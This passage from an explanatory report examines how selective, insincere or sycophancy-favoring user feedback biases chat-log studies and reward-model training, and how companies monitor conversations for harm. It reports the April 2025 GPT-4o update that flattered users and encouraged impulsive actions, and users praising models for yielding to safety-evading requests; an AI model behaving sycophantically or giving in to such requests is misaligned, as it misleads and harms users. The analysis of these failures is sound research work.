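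The difference between WildChat and the donated chats is the only one in the table that might reflect how candid people are with a chatbot. WildChat users knew that others would read their conversations, and the share of conversations about health was six percentage points lower in WildChat than in the donated chats. But the two groups also used different products, and the research teams defined health differently and used different prompts to identify it. The donated chats also run to January 2026, when people were asking ChatGPT about health more often than before. Any of these factors could account for the gap.

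### How a classifier hides a subject

OpenAI's studies don't list health as a separate broad topic. According to the README for OpenAI's Signals data, a classifier assigns each message one of 24 narrow labels, which OpenAI then groups into seven broad topics. Health shares a label with fitness, beauty and self-care, and OpenAI puts that label under "Practical Guidance," along with tutoring and how-to advice.

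The classifier sorts messages more by the kind of help someone wants than by subject. If Maya asks how to cut down on wine, her message probably counts as health. If she writes that she feels guilty about hiding her drinking from her husband, the message counts as relationships and personal reflection. If she asks for help with a letter telling him the truth, it counts as personal writing, even though the letter may be the most candid part of the conversation.

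Sampling affects the shares too. The 2025 study drew a sample of conversations and picked one message at random from each. Signals samples messages directly, so long conversations count for more. If nine chats of two messages each are about recipes and one chat of 82 messages is about a divorce, the divorce makes up 10 percent of the conversations but 82 percent of the messages.

Roy Chowdhury and Garimella applied OpenAI's categories to their donated chats to compare the results with OpenAI's. They gave each conversation a single topic, based on at most its first five exchanges, so a long chat that began with a cover letter and ended with a confession would count as writing. If long chats often become more personal toward the end, as Mollaeefar and colleagues' results suggest, this method will miss some of the most sensitive material.

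Even the split between work and personal use depends on how conversations are labeled. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella classified 55 to 64 percent of conversations in each country as personal, while Chatterji and colleagues found that more than 70 percent of messages were unrelated to work. The first estimate is lower largely because it excludes coursework, which was about as common as work. Counting coursework as non-work would raise it to roughly 80 percent.

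### Coding and sexual role-play

Coding is a useful comparison because few people are ashamed of it. Entrepreneur's *Here's How People Are Actually Using ChatGPT, According to OpenAI* contrasts programming's 4.2 percent share of ChatGPT messages with its 33 percent share of work-related conversations with Claude. The ChatGPT figure also counts messages unrelated to work. According to OpenAI, about 30 percent of consumer ChatGPT messages were work-related. Even if all the programming was for work, it would make up 14 percent of those messages, less than half of Claude's share.

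The rest of the gap probably comes from differences in who uses each product, and partly from counting messages in one case and conversations in the other. So two companies' logs can differ greatly even on a subject that nobody is hiding. The exclusions can also create a false trend. If programmers move from ChatGPT to Codex, coding will appear to decline in the Signals data even though people are asking AI for more code than before.

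Sexual content is a harder case because every explanation applies at once. Participants in Tran and colleagues' survey reported little sexual role-play. Mireshghallah and colleagues found that story requests made up a large part of WildChat, and that most were sexually explicit, based on existing shows and books, or both. In the 2025 OpenAI study, all games and role-play together made up 0.4 percent of messages.

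The OpenAI figure gives very little information about sexual conversations, because the study had no category for them. Erotic stories count as fiction, which falls under "Writing" along with emails and summaries. Asking ChatGPT to be a girlfriend counts as role-play, but that category also includes requests for a quiz.

WildChat's figure depends heavily on a few people. Story writing was the most common task in a sample that allowed many conversations from one address. When Mireshghallah and colleagues limited the sample to one conversation per address, story writing fell behind explanations and several other tasks. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), an OpenAI study, similarly found that a small group of users accounted for much of the emotional conversation. In both cases, an average share describes neither heavy users nor everyone else.

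The services also attract and keep different users. Someone who fears OpenAI will ban him has a reason to write erotica on WildChat, and if OpenAI does ban him, his messages disappear from the Signals sample. These differences could explain the gap between WildChat and ChatGPT even if everyone were equally candid on both.

The possibility that the difference comes from using two sets of labels would be easy to test. OpenAI checked its classifiers against human judgments on WildChat conversations, so it can already run them on both collections. If it added a sexual category and published the results for each collection, any remaining difference could not come from the labels being different. The classifier might still make different mistakes on each collection, since OpenAI tested it on conversations from WildChat's users and not from its own.

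Researchers need survey answers and chat logs from the same people to test how candid the answers are. OpenAI's study of emotional use linked users' answers to a pop-up survey with automated labels of their conversations. A similar study could count how many people deny sexual role-play that appears in their logs. It would miss anyone who kept the subject out of both the survey and their chats, or who deleted the chat before the researchers looked.

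## How selective and altered feedback biases preference training

Incomplete logs may lead researchers to miscount what people talk about, while incomplete or insincere preference data may change the assistant a company trains on it. How much the assistant changes depends on how the company turns people's choices into scores.

### From choices to rewards

Companies commonly train reward models with the Bradley-Terry model, a formula for ranking things from pairwise comparisons. If replies A and B have scores, or rewards, of *a* and *b*, the chance that someone picks A over B is

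*P* = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*a* − *b*))),

where exp(*x*) means the number *e*, about 2.718, raised to the power *x*. This S-shaped curve is the logistic function. If the two rewards are equal, the chance is 50 percent. If A leads by 1 it is 73 percent, and if A leads by 2 it is 88 percent. Only the difference matters, so adding 5 to both rewards changes nothing.

Training runs the formula backwards, looking for the rewards that best explain the recorded choices. With just two replies, if a share *p* of people picked A, the answer is

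*a* − *b* = ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)).

In this simple form, the model treats disagreement as random variation among users with the same tastes, but real users often disagree because they need different things.

### When one group shares less

Suppose a company compares two styles of reply. Style A answers at once, and style B first asks about the user's circumstances. Seventy percent of users ask about everyday matters and pick A with probability 0.6. The other 30 percent ask about sensitive matters, such as drinking or debt, and pick A with probability 0.2. True support for A is

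0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.48,

so B is slightly more popular.

Now suppose that 75 percent of the everyday users let the company use their choices, but only 25 percent of the sensitive group do. Out of 1,000 users, the company gets 525 records from the everyday group, 315 of them for A, and 75 from the sensitive group, 15 of them for A. A's share is then 330 out of 600, or 0.55. Although nobody lied, the estimated difference in reward moves from −0.08 to +0.20, and the company trains its assistant toward the style that most users like less.

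The standard correction is inverse-probability weighting, which weights each record by one divided by its chance of being shared. Each everyday record counts as 1/0.75, or 1.33, and each sensitive record as 1/0.25, or 4. The weighted votes for A are then 420 + 60 = 480 out of 1,000, which restores the true figure of 0.48. But the 75 people who shared sensitive records stand in for 300, so a few unusual ones can sway the result. The company must also know how often each group shares, which is hard if it can't see what people who opted out were asking about.

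A reward model takes the user's message as input along with the reply, so it might learn separately that people who ask about debt prefer B. Scarce data would then make its estimate for them less certain but not biased, as long as those who share want the same as those who don't. Having the message as input doesn't help when a sensitive message looks ordinary. If Maya asks how to sleep better without mentioning the wine she drinks, the reward model will score the replies as it would for anyone with insomnia.

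Weighting fails when sharing depends on the preference itself. Suppose that in both groups, 70 percent of the people who prefer A share their choice, but only 50 percent of those who prefer B do, perhaps because they have more painful problems. Recorded support for A is then 0.56. The company sees that 62 percent of everyday users and 54 percent of the sensitive group shared, and weights their records accordingly, but this only lowers the figure to 0.55. To recover the true figure of 0.48, it would need to weight by the 70 and 50 percent rates, which it can't calculate without knowing the preferences of people who didn't share. Statisticians call such data missing not at random.

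### When people report the wrong preference

Now let all 1,000 users share their choices, but let 15 percent of those who prefer B report A. Some may not want to look as though they need help, and others may just be polite. Recorded support becomes

0.48 + 0.15 × 0.52 = 0.558.

This is almost the same as the 0.55 that unequal sharing produced, and misreporting by 13.5 percent instead of 15 would match it exactly. The ratings alone can't show whether unequal sharing or misreporting occurred.

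Counting the users who shared nothing wouldn't settle it either, because in practice some users will withhold their choices while others alter them. Weighting wouldn't correct the misreported choices here, because everyone shared, so every record has a weight of 1.

If the company knew the misreporting rate *m*, it could correct the recorded share *p* with (*p* − *m*) / (1 − *m*), which gives 0.48 again. But there is no equivalent of the graduates' university records to show which reply a person actually preferred.

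### Who rates replies

Few users rate replies. *Reading Between the Lines* (Nam, Salawa and Chandra, 2025) examined nine weeks of conversations between 372 Google developers and the company's internal coding assistant. The developers rated about 200 of roughly 36,000 turns, or 0.6 percent.

When users rate so few replies, a small difference between how often they rate replies they like and replies they dislike can produce a large bias. Suppose users like half of all replies, and rate 0.8 percent of those they like but only 0.4 percent of those they dislike. The overall rate is 0.6 percent, as at Google, but two thirds of the ratings are thumbs-up.

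The bias can also run the other way. Frik, Bernd and colleagues (2026), in *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI*, inspected 40 products with AI features, 32 of which collected feedback. These 32 almost always asked for negative feedback, but asked for positive feedback much less often or in less detail. *From customer survey feedback to software improvements* (2025) argues that both satisfied and dissatisfied users click feedback buttons more than neutral ones do. This is plausible, but it rests on general reasoning about software, not on measurement.

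We know little about who the raters are. *Constraining Participation* (2024) reports a survey of ChatGPT users from May 2023, six months after the product launched. Daily users were more likely than others to have given a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and people who had used AI tools before were more likely to have written comments. Both associations were weak, and the sample came from Prolific and the researchers' own networks. More than half of those who had used the thumbs said they did so at least about half the times they used ChatGPT. This seems inconsistent with the Google logs, where users rated something in only 2 percent of conversations. Early adopters may have rated unusually often, but some of them probably overestimated how often they did.

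Among 78 people in the survey who had never given feedback, the most common reason was that they didn't know they could, so silence doesn't always mean that someone is hiding something.

Users who worry about privacy get little information from the feedback form. Most of the products that Frik and colleagues examined didn't explain who would see the feedback or what data would go with it. Any explanation usually appeared only after the user had clicked thumbs up or down, and some products had already sent the vote by then. The team tested a prototype form with 13 eBay customers. Many expected the company to receive the exchange that had caused the problem, but only two mentioned that it might also collect things they hadn't typed, such as their location or purchase history. Most weren't very concerned about giving feedback under their own user ID, though a few doubted that a switch for removing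 the ID would work.

These customers were imagining problems with shopping tools, so the test can't show how Maya would feel about rating a conversation about her drinking. It did show another way that preference data can miss important cases. Some people who had to report something serious, such as harmful content, skipped the thumbs and looked for a separate reporting option. If real users do this, their worst experiences may end up in a complaints queue that nobody uses to train the reward model.

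Selection biases the result only if the people who rate want something different from the people who don't. The best-known evidence that groups want different things is PRISM, by Kirk and colleagues, in which 1,500 people from 75 countries rated more than 8,000 conversations with 21 language models. According to Frik and colleagues, people's rankings of the models varied with the person, the context and the group they belonged to, and the average scores hid the preferences of minorities. This supports the worked example's assumption that groups differ in what they prefer, but not its assumption that they differ in how often they share, because everyone in PRISM had agreed to give ratings.

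### What happened to GPT-4o

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably sycophantic, meaning it flattered and agreed with users too much. It validated their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update within days.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the company's account of the cause. OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals, for qualities such as correctness and safety, and for this update it added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes that the combined changes weakened the influence of the main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check," and that user ratings probably amplified the problem because they sometimes favor agreeable replies.

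This is good evidence that ratings can push a model toward flattery, but it doesn't isolate their effect. The update also changed how the model used memory and fresh data, and OpenAI suspects that each change contributed. The company has not published a comparison with a model trained without the ratings.

The account also explains why testing didn't stop the release. Some expert testers had felt that the model was slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway, partly because users in a trial seemed to like it. Such trials measure, among other things, the rate of thumbs-up and thumbs-down. If ratings favor flattery, a model that learned to flatter from ratings will also be rated well in a trial, however many users take part. The expert testers were useful because their judgment didn't depend on these ratings.

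In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement on the episode, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. That explanation is consistent with sincere feedback, since users may have liked each flattering reply when they read it.

### Ratings of conversations that may harm the user

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study led by Anthropic researchers, compared users' ratings of conversations with signs that the conversations might harm those users. The researchers looked for "disempowerment potential", which a conversation has if it could lead the user to believe false things, or if the user hands over moral judgments or important personal decisions to the assistant. One example is a user who asks Claude to write every message to a romantic partner and sends them unchanged.

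Software classified more than 500,000 conversations that users of Claude had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. Conversations with moderate or severe potential of any of these kinds were more likely to get a thumbs-up than rated conversations overall. The pattern held across subjects, so it can't be fully explained by people rating some subjects, such as relationship advice, more favorably than others, such as code.

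The researchers also looked for signs that harm had occurred. Users who seemed to have adopted a false belief still gave more thumbs-up than average. Those who had acted on the assistant's advice, or adopted its moral judgment against their own values, gave far fewer. But the classifier often recognized these last cases because the user expressed regret, and people who have just said they regret something will naturally rate it badly. Users who regretted a message only a week later would have left their thumbs-up in place.

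The study can't show that users preferred the risky reply to a safer one, because they saw only one reply and rated the conversation as a whole. It also covers only rated conversations, so it may have the same selection problem as any other thumbs-up or thumbs-down data.

That problem matters most for the trend over time. The share of rated conversations with disempowerment potential rose during the year, as did signs that users were vulnerable. Sharma and colleagues suggest that users may have become more comfortable disclosing their troubles, or that more vulnerable people may have started to rate. As Claude made fewer basic mistakes, people who would have complained about them may also have stopped rating, leaving personal conversations as a larger share of those rated. A company could therefore mistake a change in who rates for an increase in candor.

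A bias in raw ratings doesn't always reach the reward model, because companies train on other data too. The Anthropic team tested one of the company's reward models, trained to favor helpful, honest and harmless replies, on 360 artificial prompts designed to elicit replies that disempower the user. They generated 32 replies to each prompt and had the reward model pick the best from larger and larger sets of them. If the model had favored disempowering replies, these should have become more common among its picks as the sets grew, but their share changed little. The reward model therefore neither reproduced the users' apparent preference for such replies nor counteracted it.

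### Honest preferences for flattery

All of these ratings may be sincere. If Maya enjoys a compliment and clicks thumbs-up, she has reported her preference accurately, even if the compliment does her no good. She would be misreporting it if she found the compliment silly but clicked thumbs-up because anything else would feel rude.

Some people do want affirmation. Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana (2026), in *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, used search terms related to sycophancy to collect 3,600 posts and about 140,000 comments from a ChatGPT forum on Reddit. Many users found the praise irritating, and some tested for it by proposing deliberately bad ideas. But people dealing with trauma, mental illness or isolation often sought out affirming replies for emotional support. Others on the forum worried that these people could become dependent on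 such replies. People who post about flattery aren't typical users, so we can't tell how common either attitude is, but the posts do show that a thumbs-up for flattery can be sincere.

More candid ratings would fix an insincere thumbs-up, but not one from a user who sincerely enjoys being flattered. If most users enjoy flattery and all of them rate honestly, a reward model that predicts their ratings perfectly will still favor flattery. Reweighting the ratings can't correct this, because none are missing. The company has to decide whether to give people what they like now or what they would endorse later, and it can't settle that by collecting more ratings.

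A company could find out which problem it has by changing how it collects ratings. If randomly chosen users rate flattering replies lower when they have good reason to believe nobody can link the ratings to them, the original ratings weren't candid. If their ratings fall only when the company asks again a month later, they probably meant their first ratings and then changed their minds.

### Feedback that nobody asked for

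Since few users click the thumbs-up or thumbs-down buttons, researchers have tried to infer satisfaction from what people type next. At Google, Nam and colleagues used a language model to classify the mood of developers' follow-up messages. The model found a positive or negative mood in about 8 percent of turns, more than 13 times the number that users had rated. Its label matched a human judgment in 75 percent of sampled cases.

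This method has its own selection problem. About 7 percent of the turns contained negative feedback and only 1 percent contained positive feedback, probably because people have to complain to get a better answer but don't need to say thanks. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) similarly found positive feedback in just 1.25 percent of user messages, and explains that satisfied users often end the conversation. The data don't distinguish these users from those who leave because the assistant offended them.

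Estimates of how common feedback is depend heavily on what counts as feedback. Sharma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Feedback by Design*, cite the WildFeedback collection, where about 4 percent of conversations (38,992 of 1.02 million) contained feedback. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, labeled every user message after the first in 34 WildChat conversations and found feedback in the second message of 30 of them. They counted rephrased requests and requests for clarification, which a user may not think of as feedback.

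Liu and colleagues also found that, in both WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M, messages that led to a well-received reply were slightly more toxic than randomly chosen ones. When the researchers read examples, they found users praising the model for going along with improper requests. In LMSYS-Chat-1M, many were trying to get past the model's safety rules and used praise to encourage it to continue. A company that trained on such praise as a sign of quality would reward the model for giving in to these requests.

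Automated detection adds more errors. On the fully labeled conversations, the team's best prompt for GPT-4o-mini caught only 36 percent of the feedback, and 61 percent of the messages it flagged were feedback. Liu and colleagues also used the content of complaints to write better replies and trained a model on them. The model improved on short questions but not on longer, more complex ones.

*Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) describes a newer method that learns directly from the user's next message. If that message has nothing to do with the reply, such as an arithmetic question after a request for an email, the training signal is close to zero, so irrelevant messages do little damage. But the method can't recover an objection if the user changed the subject instead of voicing it.

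Other researchers use actions such as copying a reply as feedback. In *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) point out that people may copy a good factual answer but rarely copy a comforting one, however much they like it. A reward model that treats every uncopied reply as a failure would therefore undervalue comfort. Their method, ImplicitRM, estimates the chance that the user liked each reply and the chance that a user who liked it would take an action such as copying it.

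They tested it on existing ratings by hiding some of the positive ones, with a probability that depended on the true preference. Simple weighting should fail under these conditions, and it mostly did. They scored each method by how much of the variation in true preferences it explained, where 1 is perfect.

| Data | Treating silence as dislike | Inverse-probability weighting | ImplicitRM |
|---|---|---|---|
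| HelpSteer | 0.12 | 0.06 | 0.31 |
| UltraFeedback | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.52 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 0.55 | 0.59 | 0.79 |

Weighting did poorly here partly because the weighted version also treated silence as dislike. ImplicitRM did better on all three datasets, but the silence was simulated. With real users, the copying rate gives only the product of the chance that a reader likes a reply and the chance that a reader who likes it copies it. If 10 percent of readers copy a certain kind of reply, half may have liked it and a fifth of those copied it, or a fifth may have liked it and half of those copied it. The method has to use patterns across many replies to choose between these explanations. Wang and colleagues prove that it is unbiased if its estimated probabilities are correct, but a company can't check those probabilities without knowing what the silent users thought. Wang and colleagues also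 assume that a copy always means approval, although people sometimes copy a bad answer to show a friend.

### Do paid annotators solve the problem?

A company that pays annotators can have every comparison completed, so no rating is missing because a user was shy or in a hurry. It can also choose whom to hire, which matters because raters' backgrounds affect their judgments. *Decoding Safety Feedback from Diverse Raters* (2025) describes a dataset of 107,620 online comments in which raters' religious leaning, age and sexuality had the strongest effects on how toxic they found a comment.

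But annotators rarely bring their own problems. Suppose the company in the worked example pays people to judge replies to all 1,000 users. They agree with the everyday users, but on sensitive messages they pick A half the time, while the people who wrote those messages would pick it only a fifth of the time. Support for A comes out at

0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.57.

Although the data are complete and every annotator is sincere, the result is further from 0.48 than it was when three quarters of the sensitive group shared nothing. An annotator who has never hidden a bottle may see a question about Maya's circumstances as a delay, while Maya may see it as the first sign that the assistant has understood her. If the company uses only messages users agreed to share, the annotators will never see most of the sensitive ones.

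Annotators also know that someone may check their work, so they may pick the reply a supervisor would approve of. In the survey experiments, people similarly gave more flattering accounts of themselves when an interviewer was present. Annotators know, too, that they are training an AI, and players in the ultimatum game rejected more unfair offers when they knew they were training one. Neither finding comes from annotation work, so we can't say how large these effects are among annotators.

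Monitoring people more closely can make their feedback more informative without showing whether it is candid. Chang, Gomez and colleagues (2026), in *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference*, tracked the mouse movements of 59 paid online workers and used their webcams to estimate where they looked as they read replies. Adding these signals raised a reward model's accuracy from 55 to 64 percent. A long look at a reply may mean interest, confusion or disgust, even though few people can fake their eye movements. The workers had also agreed to be watched through a webcam, which many people with something to hide would refuse.

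An annotator reading a reply that calls Maya's plan brilliant may notice more easily than Maya that the plan is poor, because the annotator isn't the one being praised. To test whether this advantage outweighs annotators' ignorance of what the user needs, researchers could have users and annotators rate the same replies to the users' own problems, then ask the users some weeks later which advice had helped. None of these studies did this.

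### Raters who try to steer the model

Some raters may misreport their preferences to change the model, as some people steer their music and video recommendations. Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues analyze this mathematically in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025). They assume that each rater wants the trained model to follow her own preferences, while the company wants to maximize raters' average satisfaction. A training method is strategyproof if no rater can get a model she likes better by misreporting.

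Two existing methods for combining diverse preferences are provably not strategyproof. With one of them, a single strategic rater can, in the worst case, make the result almost as bad as possible by exaggerating her preference about a feature that nobody, including her, really cares about. The exaggeration tips the model toward what she wants.

Kleine Buening and colleagues show that with *k* raters, any fully strategyproof method may achieve no more than 1/*k* of the best possible average satisfaction in the worst case. Their proof treats training as an election. By a classic theorem about voting, a rule that nobody can manipulate must either always follow one particular voter or always choose between the same two options, and either can turn out badly for nearly everyone.

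They therefore propose a method that is only approximately strategyproof. It estimates each rater's rewards separately and then takes the median across raters for each feature of a reply, allowing for uncertainty in the estimates. Suppose five raters value brevity at 1, 2, 2, 3 and 3. The mean is 2.2 and the median is 2. If the last rater pretends to value it at 50, the mean rises to 11.6 but the median stays at 2.

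The guarantees depend on strong assumptions. Each rater's reward must be a weighted sum of known features, and the company must be able to adjust each feature independently, for example by making replies warmer without making them longer. Each rater must also give many ratings on varied replies. One term in the bound on the method's error grows in proportion to the number of raters but shrinks only with the square root of the number of ratings each one gives. To keep that term constant with twice as many raters, the company needs four times as many ratings from each. A small team of annotators might be able to give enough ratings, but the 372 developers at Google gave only about 200 between them.

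Kleine Buening and colleagues also describe other researchers' methods, which either pay raters so that answering honestly serves them best or assume that only a limited share of the data is corrupt. Paying ordinary users is impractical. Assuming a limit on corrupt data could cover the misreporting in the worked example, where 7.8 percent of all choices were false, but the company would have to know roughly what limit to set.

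A median can also give the wrong result when everyone is honest. In the worked example, 70 percent of users mildly prefer A and 30 percent strongly prefer B. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, A leads by 0.41 for the first group and trails by 1.39 for the second. The average over all users is −0.13, which favors B, but the median is 0.41, which favors A. Using the median stops one rater from exaggerating, but it also ignores how strongly the people with sensitive problems feel, even if they all share and tell the truth.

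## Monitoring conversations for harm, and ways to collect more candid data

Ratings can show a company which replies people liked. But the company has to examine the conversations themselves to find out whether a user is planning a murder, or whether ChatGPT gave dangerous advice to a suicidal teenager. Users who know this may change what they write.

### What companies look for

According to OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), software scans what users write and their account activity, using classifiers, lists of blocked terms, and models that reason about whether a conversation looks dangerous. Trained staff then read flagged conversations in context, including the user's behavior over time. They can dismiss the flag, ban the user, or send the case for deeper investigation.

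Some misuse is visible even when users admit nothing. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) reported that the company had banned a group of Russian accounts promoting a supposed think tank in Israel. Investigators started from AI-generated social media posts and traced them to a website with copied academic work and an index that flattered Russia. People who want ChatGPT to write propaganda have to ask for it, so the request is visible even if they hide their motives. Someone in despair, however, can get help with a cover letter without mentioning how they feel. Monitoring for crises therefore depends much more on users' candor than monitoring for propaganda does.

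Companies also use conversations to find the assistant's failures. *Helping people when they need it most* (OpenAI, August 2025) acknowledged that ChatGPT's safeguards can weaken in long conversations. ChatGPT might give a suicide hotline when someone first mentions intent, but many messages later give an answer that breaks its own rules. When OpenAI more recently tested giving the model summaries of earlier safety-relevant context, safe responses improved by 52 percent in cases of potential harm to others and 39 percent in cases of suicide and self-harm. These are internal tests, but they support a good argument for monitoring, since an assistant can respond better to a person in danger if it considers what they said earlier.

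### How many users show signs of suicidal intent

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) estimated that about 0.15 percent of people who used ChatGPT in a given week had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. About 0.05 percent of messages contained explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. The company also estimated that 0.07 percent of weekly users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, and that 0.15 percent seemed unusually attached to ChatGPT. Some people belong to more than one of these groups.

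To produce the estimates, OpenAI wrote detailed descriptions of what such conversations look like, asked outside mental health experts to review its definitions, and used an automated system to flag conversations that matched. The company acknowledges that the system has to raise some false alarms to catch a useful share of the real cases.

With something this rare, even a very low rate of false alarms can inflate the estimate. Suppose 1,000 of every million users express suicidal intent in a given week, and the system catches 800 of them. If it also wrongly flags 7 of every 10,000 other users, that adds about 700 people, for a total of 1,500. The estimate would be 0.15 percent when the true figure was 0.1 percent, and nearly half the flagged users would be false alarms. OpenAI published no error rates with its estimates, and it warned that later figures may not be comparable because its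 definitions and methods will change.

### When OpenAI tells the police

In its August 2025 statement, OpenAI said a small team reviewed the conversations of users who seemed to be planning to harm others. If the reviewers found an imminent threat of serious physical harm, the company might refer the case to the police. It was not referring self-harm cases to the police, because of the "uniquely private nature" of conversations with ChatGPT.

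Two months earlier, OpenAI had decided not to report a user who later became the suspect in a mass shooting. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026) reports that the company banned the account in June 2025. In February 2026, according to Canadian police, the 18-year-old killed eight people in the town of Tumbler Ridge and injured about 25. Edelson's *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice*, a post by a law firm critical of the company, says that about a dozen employees had reviewed the account and some had wanted to contact the police. It also says that OpenAI defended its caution partly by saying that an unannounced police visit could distress a young person.

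O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, explained in a letter to Canada's AI minister why the company had not reported the account. Its rules then required evidence of credible and imminent planning, and reviewers had not found any. OpenAI had since loosened its criteria, because a user may be about to commit violence without telling ChatGPT the target, the means and the timing. Under the new rules, it would have reported the account. O'Leary dated the change to several months before the letter, which suggests that OpenAI loosened the rules before the shooting but didn't recheck accounts it had already banned. The suspect had also opened a second account, which OpenAI found only after the suspect's name became public.

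Futurism's *Too Little, Too Late* reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologized to the town in April 2026 for not alerting the police. OpenAI's policy statement that month was also firmer than the one from August. In August, the company said that it "may" refer an imminent threat to the police. In April, it said that it notifies them when conversations indicate an imminent and credible risk to others.

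OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026, according to the latest figure, which it released on October 30 (Rijo, 2026). The company gave no total for any earlier quarter and no breakdown by country, type of threat or outcome. It promised to publish a safety report every six months, starting in early 2027.

Governments also ask OpenAI for data on their own initiative. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* lists 146 requests for the content of users' communications in the first half of 2026, 620 for other account data and 28 in emergencies. The figures for the previous half-year were 75, 224 and 10. If OpenAI keeps referring people to the police at its recent rate, its referrals will outnumber government requests for content.

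In one Florida case, a referral led to an arrest. IT之家's *佛州一男子向ChatGPT描述“杀害前女友”计划，OpenAI报案了* (2026), a Chinese summary of a USA Today report, says that a 25-year-old man told ChatGPT he would kill his former girlfriend by the end of the month. OpenAI alerted the FBI, and federal agents passed two months of his messages to the local sheriff's office. Police checked on the woman, who had saved many threatening messages he had sent her, and arrested him. He pleaded guilty to three felony charges, including aggravated stalking, and received eight years' probation.

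The evidence is less clear in a Brazilian case that Rijo describes. Information from OpenAI led to the arrest of a farmer accused of discussing plans to kill his eight-year-old son. The authorities held him for 54 days and then released him with an electronic bracelet. He denies guilt, and his lawyer objects that investigators received only what he typed, without ChatGPT's replies. Without the replies, an investigator may be unable to tell a plan from a line in a story that the assistant was helping to write. The police in Florida also received only the user's side, but the woman's saved messages removed that doubt.

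People at risk of suicide face different consequences. Parents who have linked their account to a teenager's may get an alert if software and human reviewers detect acute distress. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes a feature that lets adults nominate someone for OpenAI to notify.

The alerts may not work reliably. In the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, testers explicitly discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent's, and no alerts arrived. Reviewers may have recognized some of these conversations as tests, but if they didn't, parents can't take the absence of an alert to mean that their child is safe.

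### Less harm or less candor?

Suppose that 2,000 of every million users are suicidal in a given week and 75 percent of them tell ChatGPT. A system that catches every disclosure would count 1,500 people. News then spreads that OpenAI reads alarming chats and calls the police, and only 60 percent still tell ChatGPT. The count falls to 1,200, although just as many users are suicidal. The count would also have fallen to 1,200 if only 1,600 users had been suicidal and 75 percent had still told ChatGPT. OpenAI can't tell from the count which of these happened.

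People who misunderstand the policy may hold back even if it doesn't apply to them. OpenAI ruled out police referrals for self-harm in its August 2025 statement, but someone who has only seen a headline about police reports might not know that. Maya has threatened nobody, but she might reasonably wonder what a reviewer would do about her driving to work after a night of heavy drinking.

The evidence that monitoring silences people at risk is indirect. Al-Sibai reported in Futurism that the August statement made people furious, but angry users don't necessarily change what they type. Studies found that some sensitive searches fell after the Snowden disclosures, which makes a similar effect on what people tell chatbots plausible, but those studies could not identify people who were suicidal or violent. OpenAI's crisis estimates and referral totals don't measure this effect either.

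Measuring a loss of candor would require information from outside the chats. Independent researchers could give volunteers a confidential questionnaire about suicidal thoughts and, with their permission, compare the answers with their conversations before and after a policy change. If volunteers reported the same level of risk in the questionnaires but mentioned it less in their chats, candor would have fallen. Telling a random selection of users that staff might read their chats would isolate the effect better, but it would be hard to justify ethically because the warning might stop a suicidal person from asking for help.

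OpenAI's latest changes will make the counts even harder to interpret. Constantin (2026) reports in *ChatGPT teen safety* that ChatGPT will be able to end a conversation when someone seems fixated on violence, and that OpenAI may pause an account after this happens several times. Users may learn which phrases end a chat and avoid them. The first safety report will cover July to December 2026, so OpenAI will have changed its rules partway through the period that readers will use as a baseline.

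Monitoring can still be worthwhile if it makes some people less candid. Of 100 people who are planning violence and would discuss it with an unmonitored assistant, monitoring might silence 30 and lead the police to stop 10 of the other 70. It would then have protected people even though the company hears less. Some of the 30 may also give up on a plan they can't safely research. Tumbler Ridge is a reminder that not reporting someone can also have terrible consequences.

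The balance is different for suicide. Much of the benefit can come from the assistant's reply, such as a hotline number or encouragement to call a friend, and no employee has to read the conversation to provide it. A suicidal person who stays silent for fear of a human reader loses this help too. That is a good reason to let software respond to suicidal users while limiting who reads their words, and to tell users plainly that asking for help won't bring the police. But a company can promise this only if it is true, and the company may want an exception for someone about to die.

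### Studying conversations without reading them

For some purposes, a company needs to know what users in general are doing, not what any one of them said. In 2024, Anthropic described Clio, a system built for this. A language model summarizes each conversation, leaving out identifying details. Software groups similar summaries, and the model writes a title and description for each group. The system discards groups that are too small, and employees browse the descriptions instead of the chats. In a test on artificial conversations with known topics, Clio reconstructed the mix of topics with about 94 percent accuracy.

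A system like this can reveal that many users are asking about alcohol, or that a network of accounts is producing spam. It is much less useful for finding one person with an unusual plan, because it protects privacy by discarding small groups, which removes such cases. To act on a threat, someone still has to connect it to an account and read what the user wrote.

Researchers at Google proposed a successor to Clio, Urania, in 2025. It adds random noise at several stages to limit how much any single conversation can affect the published results. This gives a mathematical guarantee, whereas Clio relies on a model to leave out the right details. However, the noise makes the results less precise.

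Summaries can't restore what users left out. Maya might mention the driving if she knew only software would read her words, but accuracy tests on artificial conversations can't show whether real users would react that way.

### A sealed mode and separate consent

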